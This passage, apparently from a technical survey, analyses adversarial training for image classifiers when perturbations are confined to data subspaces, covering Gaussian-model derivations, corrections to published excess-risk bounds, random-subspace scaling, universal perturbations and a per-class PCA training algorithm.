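where the code $z$ has $q$ independent standard Gaussian entries, $\Lambda_q$ holds the top $q$ eigenvalues, and the noise variance $\sigma^2$ is the average of the remaining ones. A change $\Delta z$ in the code moves the input by $W\Delta z$. One unit of change along axis $i$ moves the input by $\sqrt{\lambda_i - \sigma^2}$, so the same latent budget buys a longer move where the data vary more.

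### The attacker's step

Setting $W = U_q$ gives the eigenspace attack, so one calculation covers both cases. Write $v = x - \mu$ for the input's displacement from its class mean. The attacker wants to maximise the quadratic term of the loss subject to a limit on the length of $\Delta z$. The standard method replaces the limit with a price $L$, the Lagrange multiplier, on squared length:

$$\max_{\Delta z}\; \tfrac12 (v + W\Delta z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v + W\Delta z) - \tfrac{L}{2}\big(\|\Delta z\|^2 - \varepsilon^2\big).$$

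At the maximum the gradient with respect to $\Delta z$ is zero, so $W^\top\Sigma^{-1}(v + W\Delta z) = L\,\Delta z$. Collecting the terms in $\Delta z$ and applying a standard matrix identity gives

$$\Delta z^* = (LI - W^\top\Sigma^{-1}W)^{-1}W^\top\Sigma^{-1}v = W^\top(L\Sigma - WW^\top)^{-1}(x-\mu).$$

$L$ takes the value at which the perturbation uses the full budget, so a large $L$ corresponds to a small budget. $L$ must exceed the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top\Sigma^{-1}W$. If $L$ is below that eigenvalue, the loss grows faster than the penalty along some direction, and the penalised problem has no maximum.

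The formula is easier to read one axis at a time. Suppose the model's covariance has the same eigenvectors as the data's, with eigenvalues $s_i$. The eigenspace attack then moves the input by

$$\delta_i = \frac{v_i}{L s_i - 1} \quad (i \le q), \qquad \delta_i = 0 \quad (i > q).$$

The perturbation moves each input further from its class mean. For a given displacement from that mean, the push is strongest along the axes where the model's variance is small.

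### The trainer's step

If every perturbation has to have length $\varepsilon$, the price $L$ differs from one input to the next, and the average over inputs has no simple form. Ilyas and colleagues therefore exchange the expectation and the maximum. The attacker chooses a single rule for perturbing all inputs, and the budget limits only the average squared length:

$$\min_{\mu,\Sigma}\; \max_{\mathbb{E}\|\Delta z(x)\|^2 = \varepsilon^2}\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell\big(x + W\Delta z(x);\, \mu, \Sigma\big).$$

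Now $L$ is the same for every input, and the best rule multiplies $x-\mu$ by a fixed matrix, so an input twice as far from its class mean in the same direction moves twice as far. An attacker who only has to meet the budget on average is at least as strong as one who must meet it on every input. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this difference vanishes in high dimensions, because the length of a Gaussian vector is then nearly constant. However, this requires the perturbation to be spread over many directions. If most of it lies along a few low-variance axes, its length still varies widely between inputs, however large $d$ is.

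The trainer can now use Danskin's theorem, which says that the gradient of a worst-case loss is the gradient of the ordinary loss with the worst perturbation held fixed. The likelihood problem is convex when written in terms of $\Sigma^{-1}$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so a point where this gradient is zero is a global minimum. With the attacker's rule fixed, the best fit has the mean and covariance of the perturbed data. The mean stays at $\mu_*$. Along each axis of the eigenspace, the attack stretches displacements by a factor of $1 + 1/(Ls_i-1)$, so the variance must satisfy

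$$s_i = \lambda_i\left(1 + \frac{1}{Ls_i - 1}\right)^2.$$

Taking the square root and rearranging turns this into a quadratic equation in $\sqrt{s_i}$:

$$s_i - \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\sqrt{s_i} - \frac1L = 0.$$

Its positive root gives the trained eigenvalue:

$$\frac{s_i}{\lambda_i} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i} + \sqrt{\frac14 + \frac{1}{L\lambda_i}} \quad (i\le q), \qquad s_i = \lambda_i \quad (i>q).$$

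Each eigenvalue in the subspace rises by a similar amount, between $1/L$ and $2/L$, so small eigenvalues grow by the largest factors. Setting $q = d$ recovers the unrestricted solution of Ilyas and colleagues, who describe it as a blend of the data covariance with the identity matrix. The classifier then relies less on low-variance directions, even when they are useful for ordinary classification.

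Eigenvalues outside the subspace do not change, because the attacker never moves the data in those directions. The likelihood fixes the off-subspace weights at the values ordinary training would give, whereas the margin losses of the previous section did not constrain them.

The quadratic also links $L$ to the budget. Along axis $i$ the perturbation has variance $1/(L^2 s_i)$, so

$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{1}{L^2}\sum_{i\le q}\frac{1}{s_i}.$$

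When the budget is small, $L$ is therefore inversely proportional to $\varepsilon$. In Ilyas and colleagues' theorem, $L$ grows like $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ only because the proof uses $\varepsilon$ for the squared length.

### A worked example

In an example with three axes, the variances are 4, 1 and 0.25, and the class mean is $(1,1,1)$, so the classes are equally far apart along each axis. Ordinary training gives weights of 0.25, 1 and 4, so the axis with the least variance gets the largest weight. The table shows the results of training with $L = 8$. The last row instead shows eigenspace training with a different $L$ that matches the unrestricted attacker's budget.

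| | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the data | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Factor from unrestricted training, $L=8$ | 1.06 | 1.24 | 1.87 |
| Weight, ordinary training | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |
| Weight, unrestricted training, $L=8$ | 0.24 | 0.81 | 2.14 |
| Weight, eigenspace training, $q=2$, $L=8$ | 0.24 | 0.81 | 4 |
| Weight, eigenspace training, $q=2$, same budget | 0.22 | 0.70 | 4 |

Unrestricted training nearly halves the third weight. Eigenspace training with $q=2$ leaves it at 4.

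The same $L$ corresponds to different budgets for the two attackers. With $L=8$, the unrestricted attacker's root-mean-square perturbation length is 0.223, and about two thirds of the squared length goes to the third axis. The eigenspace attacker cannot perturb that axis, so its length at $L=8$ is only 0.128. If its budget is raised to 0.223, $L$ falls to about 4.3 and the first two eigenvalues grow by factors of 1.11 and 1.43. For the same budget, restricted training therefore protects the directions inside the subspace more than unrestricted training does.

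A linear classifier's decisions depend only on the relative sizes of its weights, so lowering the first two weights while the third stays at 4 makes the classifier depend more on the third axis. This increases the boundary tilt, which Tanay and Griffin measure as the angle between $w$ and the line joining the class means. The angle is 42.8° after ordinary training, 37.0° after unrestricted adversarial training and 45.6° after eigenspace training with the same budget. For the unrestricted case, Ilyas and colleagues prove that the largest such angle over all possible class means is smaller after adversarial training than after ordinary training.

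### Perturbing the latent code

Suppose that the covariance has rank $q$, so that the data do not vary at all outside the top $q$ eigenvectors and $\sigma^2 = 0$. A latent ball of radius $\varepsilon$ then corresponds, in input space, to an ellipsoid with the same proportions as the data, whose half-axes have length $\varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. The quadratic becomes

$$s_i - \sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\sqrt{s_i} - \frac{\lambda_i}{L} = 0,$$

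and its solution multiplies all $q$ eigenvalues by the same factor:

$$\frac{s_i}{\lambda_i} = \frac12 + \frac1L + \sqrt{\frac14+\frac1L} = \left(1 + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt q}\right)^2.$$

The last form follows from substituting the average squared latent budget. For $L=8$ the factor is 1.24.

Scaling the whole covariance by a constant divides every weight by that constant, which does not change the sign of $w^\top x$. Latent-space training on rank-$q$ data therefore produces the same classifications as ordinary training. It only makes the model less confident, since the log-odds between the classes shrink by the same factor. The attacker's ellipsoid has the same shape as the data, so training against it does not favor one direction over another.

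The two restricted attacks also differ in the directions in which they move the data. Within the eigenspace, the perturbation's variance along each axis is proportional to $1/s_i$, so it is greatest along the axes with the least variance. In latent space, it is proportional to $\lambda_i$. With the first two axes of the example and $L=8$, 77% of the eigenspace perturbation's squared length is on the second axis, whereas 80% of the latent perturbation's is on the first. Xiao and colleagues illustrated this difference in a two-dimensional simulation that alternated the attacker's and trainer's steps. Eigenspace training lengthened the short axis of the data's ellipse, and latent-space training lengthened both axes.

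If the data are only nearly of rank $q$, encoding and decoding change an input even without an attack. Xiao and colleagues' main version encodes each input as its most probable code and decodes that code without noise. This multiplies displacements along axis $i$ of the subspace by $(\lambda_i-\sigma^2)/\lambda_i$ and removes everything outside the subspace. In the example with $q=2$, it keeps 94% of a displacement along the first axis, 75% along the second and none along the third. The trained variance along the third axis is then zero, and the classifier's weight there is undefined.

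Two other versions in the paper's appendix add random noise back. Both give the decoded data variance $\lambda_i$ inside the subspace and $\sigma^2$ outside it. For the example, the factors with $L=8$ are 1.22 and 1.18, so the larger eigenvalue grows slightly more. The classifier also changes, but only slightly.

### How much loss the attack adds

Xiao and colleagues also calculate the excess risk, which is the extra loss an attack causes on a model that has had only ordinary training. For the latent attack on rank-$q$ data, their derivation gives

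$$\frac q2\left[\left(1+\frac{1}{L-1}\right)^2 - 1\right] = \frac{q}{L-1} + \frac{q}{2(L-1)^2}.$$

They state that this is of order $q/L^2$. For large $L$, however, the first term on the right dominates, and it is of order $q/L$, which is larger by a factor of $L$. With $q = 98$ and $L = 100$, the full expression equals 0.995, while $q/L^2$ is 0.0098.

The result is clearer in terms of the budget. For the ordinarily trained model, an average squared latent budget of $\varepsilon^2$ means $1/(L-1) = \varepsilon/\sqrt q$, so the excess risk is

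$$\varepsilon\sqrt q + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}.$$

For small budgets, the added loss is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and to the square root of the dimension. It is linear in $\varepsilon$ because the loss is lowest at the class mean, and a typical input lies some distance from that mean, where the slope is nonzero.

This case also shows how much error averaging the budget introduces. If every latent perturbation must have length $\varepsilon$, the exact excess risk has the same form, but with the mean length of a standard Gaussian vector in place of $\sqrt q$. This mean length is 0.80 instead of 1 in one dimension, and 3.08 instead of 3.16 in ten. In 98 dimensions the error is about 0.3%.

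For the eigenspace attack the excess risk is

$$\frac12\sum_{i\le q}\left[\left(1+\frac{1}{L\lambda_i-1}\right)^2-1\right].$$

Xiao and colleagues bound it below by a multiple of $1/(\lambda_q L)^2$ and above by a multiple of $q/(\lambda_q L)^2$, where $\lambda_q$ is the smallest eigenvalue in the subspace. For large $L$ the corrected orders are $1/(\lambda_q L)$ and $q/(\lambda_q L)$. The published lower bound is still true but too low, and the upper bound fails. In terms of a small budget, the excess risk is approximately

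$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i\le q}\frac1{\lambda_i}}.$$

In the worked example, this is $1.12\,\varepsilon$ for the first two axes and $2.29\,\varepsilon$ for all three, so including the low-variance axis roughly doubles it. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total variance, the unrestricted excess risk is smallest when all eigenvalues are equal.

Xiao and colleagues' formula for latent attacks is also wrong when the data are not exactly of rank $q$. It includes the logarithm of the ratio of the determinants of the decoded and original covariances, but the determinant terms should cancel because the excess risk compares two losses of the same fixed model. None of these corrections changes the trained covariances, which come from a separate derivation. If anything, the corrections strengthen the paper's argument that on-manifold attacks do substantial damage, because the true excess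 risk at small budgets is larger than stated.

### Data with no variance outside the subspace

According to Xiao and colleagues, the excess risk of an unrestricted attack is infinite when the data lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. They take this as a sign that unrestricted attacks concentrate on off-manifold directions. The infinity comes from inverting a covariance matrix that has zero eigenvalues. A model with zero variance in some direction gives zero density to any input outside the subspace, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

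Even without an attack, the likelihood is not a usable loss for such data. Nguyen, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2018) show in *Distributionally Robust Inverse Covariance Estimation* that this ordinary training problem has no minimum. The loss falls without limit as the trainer shrinks the model's variance along a direction in which the data do not vary. This happens whenever there are fewer examples than dimensions, because the sample covariance is then singular.

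An input can also have infinite loss and still be classified correctly. If the class means lie in the subspace with the rest of the data, then $\mu_i = 0$ for every direction outside it, and the weight $\mu_i/\lambda_i$ is zero for any positive $\lambda_i$, however small. An off-subspace perturbation then makes the input look impossible under both classes but favours neither. In this model, a low-variance direction makes the classifier vulnerable only if the class means differ along it. Ilyas and colleagues call such a direction a non-robust feature because it helps predict the label but a small perturbation can reverse what it indicates.

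Nguyen and colleagues study a robust version of the problem, but their aim is to guard against errors in estimating the covariance. They minimise the worst loss over all Gaussian distributions within a given Wasserstein distance of the fitted one. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square movement that turns one distribution into the other, so the limit on it works like the average squared budget. For data with mean zero, their optimality condition reduces to the quadratic for unrestricted training, with their multiplier in place of $L$.

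Their min-max problem has a unique solution even when the covariance is singular, unlike the ordinary problem. In directions where the data have no variance, the formula above, with $\lambda_i = 0$, gives a trained variance of $1/L$. As the budget grows, the trained eigenvalues become more equal. If perturbations are restricted to the data subspace, the trained variance outside it stays at zero, and the likelihood problem still has no minimum.

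### Likelihood and classification error

The formulas describe the best model for a likelihood loss, which may not be the best classifier. The likelihood attacker pushes each input away from its own class mean, whichever side it is on. This moves half of the inputs further from the decision boundary and makes them easier to classify.

An attacker trying to cause errors behaves differently. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate an earlier result giving the classifier with the lowest possible error under attack. The optimal attack moves all inputs of a class by the same vector $z$ towards the other class. It chooses $z$, within the budget, to bring the means as close together as possible, measuring distance relative to the data's variance. The best classifier has weights $\Sigma_*^{-1}(\mu_* - z)$, which for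 an $\ell_2$ budget smaller than the length of $\mu_*$ works out as

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + c}.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the budget and the class means. Likelihood training also adds a roughly constant amount to each eigenvalue, so the two solutions have nearly the same form when $L\lambda_i$ is large. But the amount it adds does not depend on the class means. In the worked example with a budget of 0.223, the best classifier adds 0.068 to each eigenvalue, whereas unrestricted likelihood training adds between 0.22 and 0.25.

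The error rates follow from the Gaussian distribution of the margins. An unrestricted attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ on each input causes an error with probability

$$\bar\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\mu_* - \varepsilon\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_* w}}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. For a restricted attacker, $\|U_q^\top w\|_2$ replaces $\|w\|_2$. The next table gives the errors for the worked example, with a budget of 0.223 in both training and attack.

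| Classifier | No attack | Attack in first two axes | Unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.10% | 1.42% | 2.94% |
| Eigenspace training, $q=2$ | 1.15% | 1.40% | 3.18% |
| Unrestricted likelihood training | 1.25% | 1.75% | 3.01% |
| Lowest possible error under unrestricted attack | 1.12% | 1.50% | 2.90% |

The differences are small, but they show that improving the training objective can raise the error rate. Unrestricted likelihood training gives slightly more errors than ordinary training against the attack budget used in training, because it reduces the third weight too far. It helps against a stronger attack with a budget of 0.5, where its error is 7.6%, compared with 8.2% for ordinary training and 9.1% for eigenspace training.

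Eigenspace training gives the lowest error of the four against attacks in the first two axes and the highest against unrestricted attacks. Changing the loss to classification error would not remove this weakness, because if $z$ has to lie in the subspace, the optimal weights outside it are still $\mu_i/\lambda_i$, the same as after ordinary training.

These results all assume that the trainer knows the true mean and covariance. Dan and colleagues prove that estimating both from $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, then substituting the estimates into the formula for the best classifier, adds an error proportional to $d/n$. The assumption is therefore reasonable only when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

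### Eigenvalue shifts measured on images

In the Gaussian model, the trained covariance equals the covariance of the perturbed data. A neural network has no fitted covariance to compare with the formulas, but the covariance of its perturbed data can be measured. Xiao and colleagues took networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against either ordinary PGD or latent perturbations. They generated worst-case perturbations of the images against each network and compared the eigenvalues of the perturbed and original datasets. The generative model was a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it, with 10 latent dimensions for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10.

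The eigenvalues shifted in the predicted directions. Latent perturbations increased the ten largest eigenvalues but not the smallest. Unrestricted perturbations increased the smallest eigenvalues and left the largest nearly unchanged. The same pattern held within each class. The latent perturbations also lay mainly along the top eigenvectors, as the model predicts.

This agreement is only qualitative, because Xiao and colleagues present the shifts only as plots, without estimating $L$ or checking the predicted factors. They do not test whether latent training multiplies all the eigenvalues in the subspace equally, which distinguishes its formula from other ways of enlarging the top eigenvalues. They also do not measure the shifts for eigenspace training with $q$ smaller than $d$, so its formula is untested on images.

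Simpler effects would produce much of the same pattern. Independent random noise adds the same variance in every direction, which is a large relative change only for the smallest eigenvalues. The unrestricted result could therefore come from almost any perturbation that is spread across the pixels and unrelated to the image. For the latent perturbations, the autoencoder is a confounder. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that it blurs CIFAR-10 images, and blurring removes fine detail, where images have little variance. The smallest eigenvalues could stay low for that reason alone. Comparing the perturbed images with unperturbed reconstructions, and with images carrying random noise of the same length, would separate these effects from those of adversarial training.

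## How much strength an attacker loses when confined to a subspace

For a linear classifier, confining the attacker to a subspace lengthens the smallest label-changing perturbation by a factor of $\|w\|_2/\|U^\top w\|_2$. If the subspace is random, its dimension determines the typical factor, although the dimension does not appear in the formula.

### The random baseline

Suppose the subspace has dimension $m$ and a uniformly random orientation. Only its angle to $w$ matters, so we can equally fix the subspace as the span of the first $m$ coordinate axes and let $w/\|w\|_2$ be a random unit vector. The $d$ squared coordinates of that vector add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages $1/d$. The first $m$ therefore contribute $m/d$ on average:

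$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|U^\top w\|_2^2}{\|w\|_2^2}\right] = \frac md, \qquad\text{so the perturbation must grow by about } \sqrt{\frac dm}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, with $d = 3{,}072$, confining an attacker to a random subspace of dimension $m = 30$ reduces its strength by a factor of about 10. The factor varies with the subspace drawn, but it is between 8 and 13.5 for 95% of draws.

An attacker's strength scales with the square root of the number of dimensions available, so an attacker who loses 99% of the dimensions loses only about 90% of their strength. The restricted attack can still be hard to see. If an unrestricted perturbation of length 0.1 fools a network, the restricted one needs a length of about 1, which is only 4.6/255 per value when spread evenly over the image.

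An attacker confined to a single random direction is much weaker. Here $\sqrt{d/m}$ is 55, and the factor exceeds 82 in half of all draws because a random direction is often almost perpendicular to $w$. A network can therefore withstand random noise far larger than the adversarial perturbations that fool it.

### Semi-random noise

Fawzi and colleagues use the term semi-random noise for perturbations in which the subspace is random but the attacker searches it for the worst direction. They prove that the $\sqrt{d/m}$ scaling also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the decision boundary is flat enough. Let $r$ be the distance from an input to the boundary between two classes, and $r_S$ the distance when the attacker has to stay in the random subspace. To measure curvature, they fit the largest possible ball against each point of the boundary, on each side. The curvature $\kappa$ is the inverse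 of the smallest radius they get this way. If

$$\kappa\, r \le \frac{0.2}{\zeta_2}\,\frac md,$$

then with probability at least $1-4\delta$

$$0.875\,\sqrt{\zeta_1}\,\sqrt{\frac dm} \;\le\; \frac{r_S}{r} \;\le\; 1.45\,\sqrt{\zeta_2}\,\sqrt{\frac dm}.$$

The constants $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ depend on $m$ and $\delta$ but not on $d$, and both approach 1 as $m$ grows. With more than two classes, the curvature condition applies only to boundaries with classes close enough to affect the result.

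The guarantee is loose for small subspaces. With $d = 3{,}072$, $m = 30$ and $\delta = 0.01$, it places the factor between 6 and 28. It also requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 1,900 times $r$, and smaller subspaces require an even flatter boundary.

Real networks follow the $\sqrt{d/m}$ scaling much more closely than the theorem guarantees. For each network, Fawzi and colleagues measured $r_S/r$ on 1,000 images, using a new random subspace for each image, and divided the average by $\sqrt{d/m}$. When the subspace dimension was 1% of the input dimension, the result was 1.05 for a small network on MNIST, 1.10 for one on CIFAR-10, and 1.04 for two larger networks on ImageNet.

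An attack can succeed even when the subspace is not fully random. In one demonstration, the allowed perturbations were combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in random positions and sizes. The subspace had one dimension for every 228 in the image, yet it contained a perturbation too faint to see that changed the predicted label.

### Budgets in other norms

The square root is specific to the $\ell_2$ norm. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, found that the success of PGD with an $\ell_p$ budget depends almost entirely on

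$$\varepsilon\left(\frac md\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q = 1,$$

for $p > 1$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, $q = 1$, so the budget has to grow by $d/m$. In the CIFAR-10 example this is a factor of 102 instead of 10.

Against a linear classifier, an attacker who can change $m$ of the $d$ coordinates by up to $\varepsilon$ each can lower the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the corresponding absolute weights $|w_i|$. If the coordinates are chosen at random, that sum averages $m/d$ of the sum over all $d$ coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues tested the rule on 10,000 ImageNet images. The curves of attack success against budget differed widely between values of $m$, but nearly coincided once they rescaled the budgets.

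The derivation for $\ell_\infty$ requires the subspace to be the span of coordinate axes, so it fits an attacker who controls some of the features, as in vertical federated learning, better than one confined to a subspace that isn't aligned with the axes, such as a top eigenspace. In the experiments, attack success dropped substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. That threshold depends on the perturbation budgets tested, so the scaling rule is more useful.

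### Directions that many images share

An attacker who can choose the subspace does much better than the random baseline, because a network's gradients at different images tend to point in related directions. The clearest evidence is the universal perturbation, a single vector that changes the predicted labels of most images when added to them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), one such vector of length 2,000, about 4% of the length of a typical image, changed the labels of 85% of test images on CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. A random vector of the same length changed the labels of 10%.

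To explain the difference, the paper examines the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images. Each perturbation meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so it gives a normal vector to the boundary. The singular values of the matrix of these normals fell quickly, whereas those of randomly oriented vectors would fall slowly, so most of the normals lay near a common low-dimensional subspace. A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the top 100 singular vectors changed the labels of 38% of new images. Choosing the right subspace raised the rate from 10% to 38% without any search inside it.

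An attacker needs little data to find shared directions. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) used 16 images to compute a perturbation that changed 56% of predicted labels.

Training against a few shared directions does not remove the weakness. *Universal adversarial perturbations* also reports training the VGG-F network further on images altered with a pool of ten universal perturbations. A newly computed perturbation then changed 76.2% of labels, compared with 93.7% before, and 80.0% after a second round with a new pool. However, the pool was fixed during each round, so this training was weaker than solving the inner maximisation again at every step.

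### A bound from margin and alignment

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, derive a lower bound on how many inputs an attacker can fool within a given subspace $V$. They consider a classifier with two classes that predicts the sign of $f(x)$, and an attacker who wants to turn positive predictions negative. The bound uses three quantities:

- The fooling rate $\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon)$ is the share of positive inputs that some perturbation in $V$, of length at most $\varepsilon$, turns negative.
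- The normalised margin $M(x) = f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$ is the distance from a positive input to the boundary if $f$ is linear.
- The alignment of $V$ at $x$ is the length of the projection onto $V$ of the unit vector $\eta(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. It is 1 if the gradient lies in $V$ and 0 if it is perpendicular to $V$.

Suppose the alignment is at least $\alpha$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of positive inputs, and the gradient has length at least $\beta$ for all but a fraction $\gamma$. Suppose also that the gradient changes by at most $\theta$ within a distance $R$ of any input. Then, for $\varepsilon \le R$ and $\alpha > \theta/\beta$,

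$$\mathrm{FR}(V;\varepsilon) \;\ge\; \Pr\Big[M(X) \le \big(\alpha - \tfrac{\theta}{\beta}\big)\,\varepsilon\Big] - \delta - \gamma,$$

where the probability is over positive inputs. For a random subspace, the bound applies to the average fooling rate.

In the proof, the attacker steps against the projected gradient. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length $s$ would lower $f$ by at least $s\alpha\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. Changes in the gradient can reduce this decrease by at most $s\theta$, so the step reaches the boundary once $s$ is at least $M(x)/(\alpha-\theta/\beta)$.

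When the gradient is nearly constant, confinement reduces the effective budget from $\varepsilon$ to $\alpha\varepsilon$. A random subspace has $\alpha \approx \sqrt{m/d}$, which gives the earlier baseline. To find a better subspace, the attacker can average the matrix $\eta(x)\eta(x)^\top$ over the inputs and take its top $k$ eigenvectors. These describe how the gradients vary, whereas PCA describes how the data vary. The eigenvalues add up to 1, and the sum $s_k$ of the largest $k$ is the highest average squared alignment that any $k$-dimensional subspace can have. For any $\alpha < \sqrt{s_k}$, the alignment is at least $\alpha$ for all but a fraction

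$$\delta = \frac{1-s_k}{1-\alpha^2}$$

of inputs. If 30 eigenvectors give $s_k = 0.9$, for example, then at least 87% of inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more. A random subspace of dimension 30 in the CIFAR-10 input space has an alignment of about 0.1.

With $k = 1$, the subspace is a line, the case closest to a universal perturbation. If every gradient pointed the same way, $s_1$ would be 1 and the attacker would lose no strength on that line. A universal perturbation is slightly more restrictive because the attacker cannot adjust its length or sign for each input. For example, against a two-class linear classifier, a fixed vector that turns positive predictions negative also pushes negative inputs further from the boundary.

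An earlier version of the paper, *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), proves a result for universal perturbations that does not require alignment. If the positive inputs uniformly fill a ball of radius 1, moving them by $\varepsilon$ in any fixed direction pushes at least a fraction $1-e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/8}$ of them out of it. With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 98%. A similar theorem covers other bounded regions, but it guarantees only that some such direction exists. Both theorems require data that fill the region in all $d$ dimensions, and images near a low-dimensional subspace do not.

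The alignment bound does not depend on the data having such a shape, but it covers only two-class problems, and Dohmatob and colleagues verify its conditions only for networks whose weights are random or barely change during training. In their experiments, which included fully trained and adversarially trained networks, the measured fooling rates stayed above the predicted ones. However, they computed the predictions with $\theta = 0$ and $R = \infty$, as if the gradient never changed, so for a trained network the prediction is a good approximation but not a guarantee.

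If $f$ is convex and the alignment is at most $\tilde\alpha$ at every positive input, the fooling rate is at most $\Pr[M(X)\le\tilde\alpha\varepsilon]$. Deep networks are generally not convex, so this bound does not apply to them, and low alignment does not prove that they are safe.

### Fifty directions around each image

A shared subspace has to suit many images at once. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) instead measured how many directions from each image reach a nearby decision boundary. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on up to 50 directions. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained against unrestricted perturbations with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. The table shows accuracy after a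 perturbation along the first, second or tenth direction.

| Length | Standard, 1st | Standard, 2nd | Standard, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 2nd | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 95.25% | 95.25% | 90.83% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.1 | 51.43% | 62.86% | 83.82% | 86.29% | 90.83% | 90.83% |
| 0.25 | 1.91% | 4.76% | 10.48% | 79.93% | 89.01% | 90.83% |
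| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 65.40% | 84.47% | 87.20% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36.33% | 54.50% | 73.57% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.72% | 5.45% | 17.26% |

A perturbation of length 0.5 along any one of the ten directions fooled the standard network on every image. Adversarial training moved the decision boundary away from the images in all ten directions, but it gave little protection in any of them once perturbations reached length 2. These distances are upper limits, since a better search might find shorter perturbations.

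A linear classifier could not produce this pattern. With two classes, any direction perpendicular to the first runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With ten classes, the differences between the classes' weight vectors span at most nine dimensions, so the search would find at most nine directions. The search found 50 for every CIFAR-10 image, so the network's nonlinearity must account for many of them.

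Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curved much more within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones. This is consistent with the $\sqrt{d/m}$ rule, because a boundary can be flat enough along random directions for the rule to hold and still curve considerably along the directions an attacker would choose. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially in the adversarial subspaces.

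Paiton and colleagues show these curvatures only in plots, but they checked their formula on spheres, whose curvatures are known. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, where every curvature is 1, one earlier formula was off by about 150 on average, while theirs was correct to within rounding error.

They also sampled random combinations of the adversarial directions and found that the distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added dimensions. This result probably overstates the attacker's strength, because they left out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values. These exclusions made up as much as 60% of samples for the standard network and 40% for the adversarially trained one.

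The number of close directions also varies between datasets. On MNIST, a perturbation of length 2 along the first direction reduced the standard network's accuracy to 1.77%, but one of the same length along the tenth reduced it only to 93.55%. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, partly because most MNIST pixels are near the limits of the allowed range.

### What this implies for a data subspace

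The top 98 principal components of CIFAR-10 make up 3.2% of the input dimensions. If they were randomly oriented relative to the network's gradients, an attacker confined to them would need perturbations about 5.6 times as long as an unrestricted attacker's. But the network learns from the same data that determine the components, so there is no reason to expect a random orientation. To first order, the factor would be 1.4 if half of the gradient's squared length lay in the subspace, and 32 if a thousandth did. Because the dimension is 98 in both cases, finding the attacker's strength requires measuring the gradients.

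Training also changes the alignment. In the three-axis Gaussian example, the attacker confined to the first two axes needs perturbations 4.0 times as long as the unrestricted attacker's before training. Eigenspace training raises the ratio to 5.5 while making the classifier more vulnerable to unrestricted attacks.

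## Training against perturbations in an estimated linear subspace

For real images, one has to estimate the data subspace from the training set before restricting perturbations to it. Xiao and colleagues estimate it using principal component analysis, one class at a time, to extend eigenspace training from the Gaussian model to deep networks.

### The algorithm

The first two steps take place once, before training starts. The rest repeat for every batch of images.

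1. For each class $y$, calculate the covariance matrix of the training images with that label.
2. Keep the $q$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as the columns of a matrix $U_y$.
3. For each image $x$ in the batch, start with coordinates $\Delta z = 0$, or with a random $\Delta z$ no longer than $\varepsilon$.
4. Calculate the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the input at $x + U_y\Delta z$, and move $\Delta z$ a fixed distance in the direction of $U_y^\top g$. If $\Delta z$ is now longer than $\varepsilon$, shorten it to $\varepsilon$.
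5. Repeat step 4 $K$ times, then map the result back to an image, $x' = x + U_y\Delta z$.
6. Update the network's parameters to lower the loss on $x'$ with label $y$.

Keeping the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues in step 2 gives an off-manifold version, which Xiao and colleagues use for comparison.

The number of images per class limits how many eigenvectors the trainer can estimate. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, more than its 3,072 input dimensions. CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, has only 500 per class, so each covariance matrix has at most 499 nonzero eigenvalues. The remaining eigenvectors are an arbitrary basis for the directions in which that class's training images do not vary, so "the bottom 500" is not a well-defined subspace.

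Using a separate subspace for each class also makes the perturbation depend on the label. A network could learn to recognise the class from the direction of the perturbation, and would then look more robust to these attacks than it is.

Step 4 relies on the $\ell_2$ budget, because shortening a perturbation keeps its direction and so leaves it in the subspace. The standard $\ell_\infty$ projection, as *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) describes it, clips each coordinate to $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$, which can change the perturbation's direction and move it out of the subspace.

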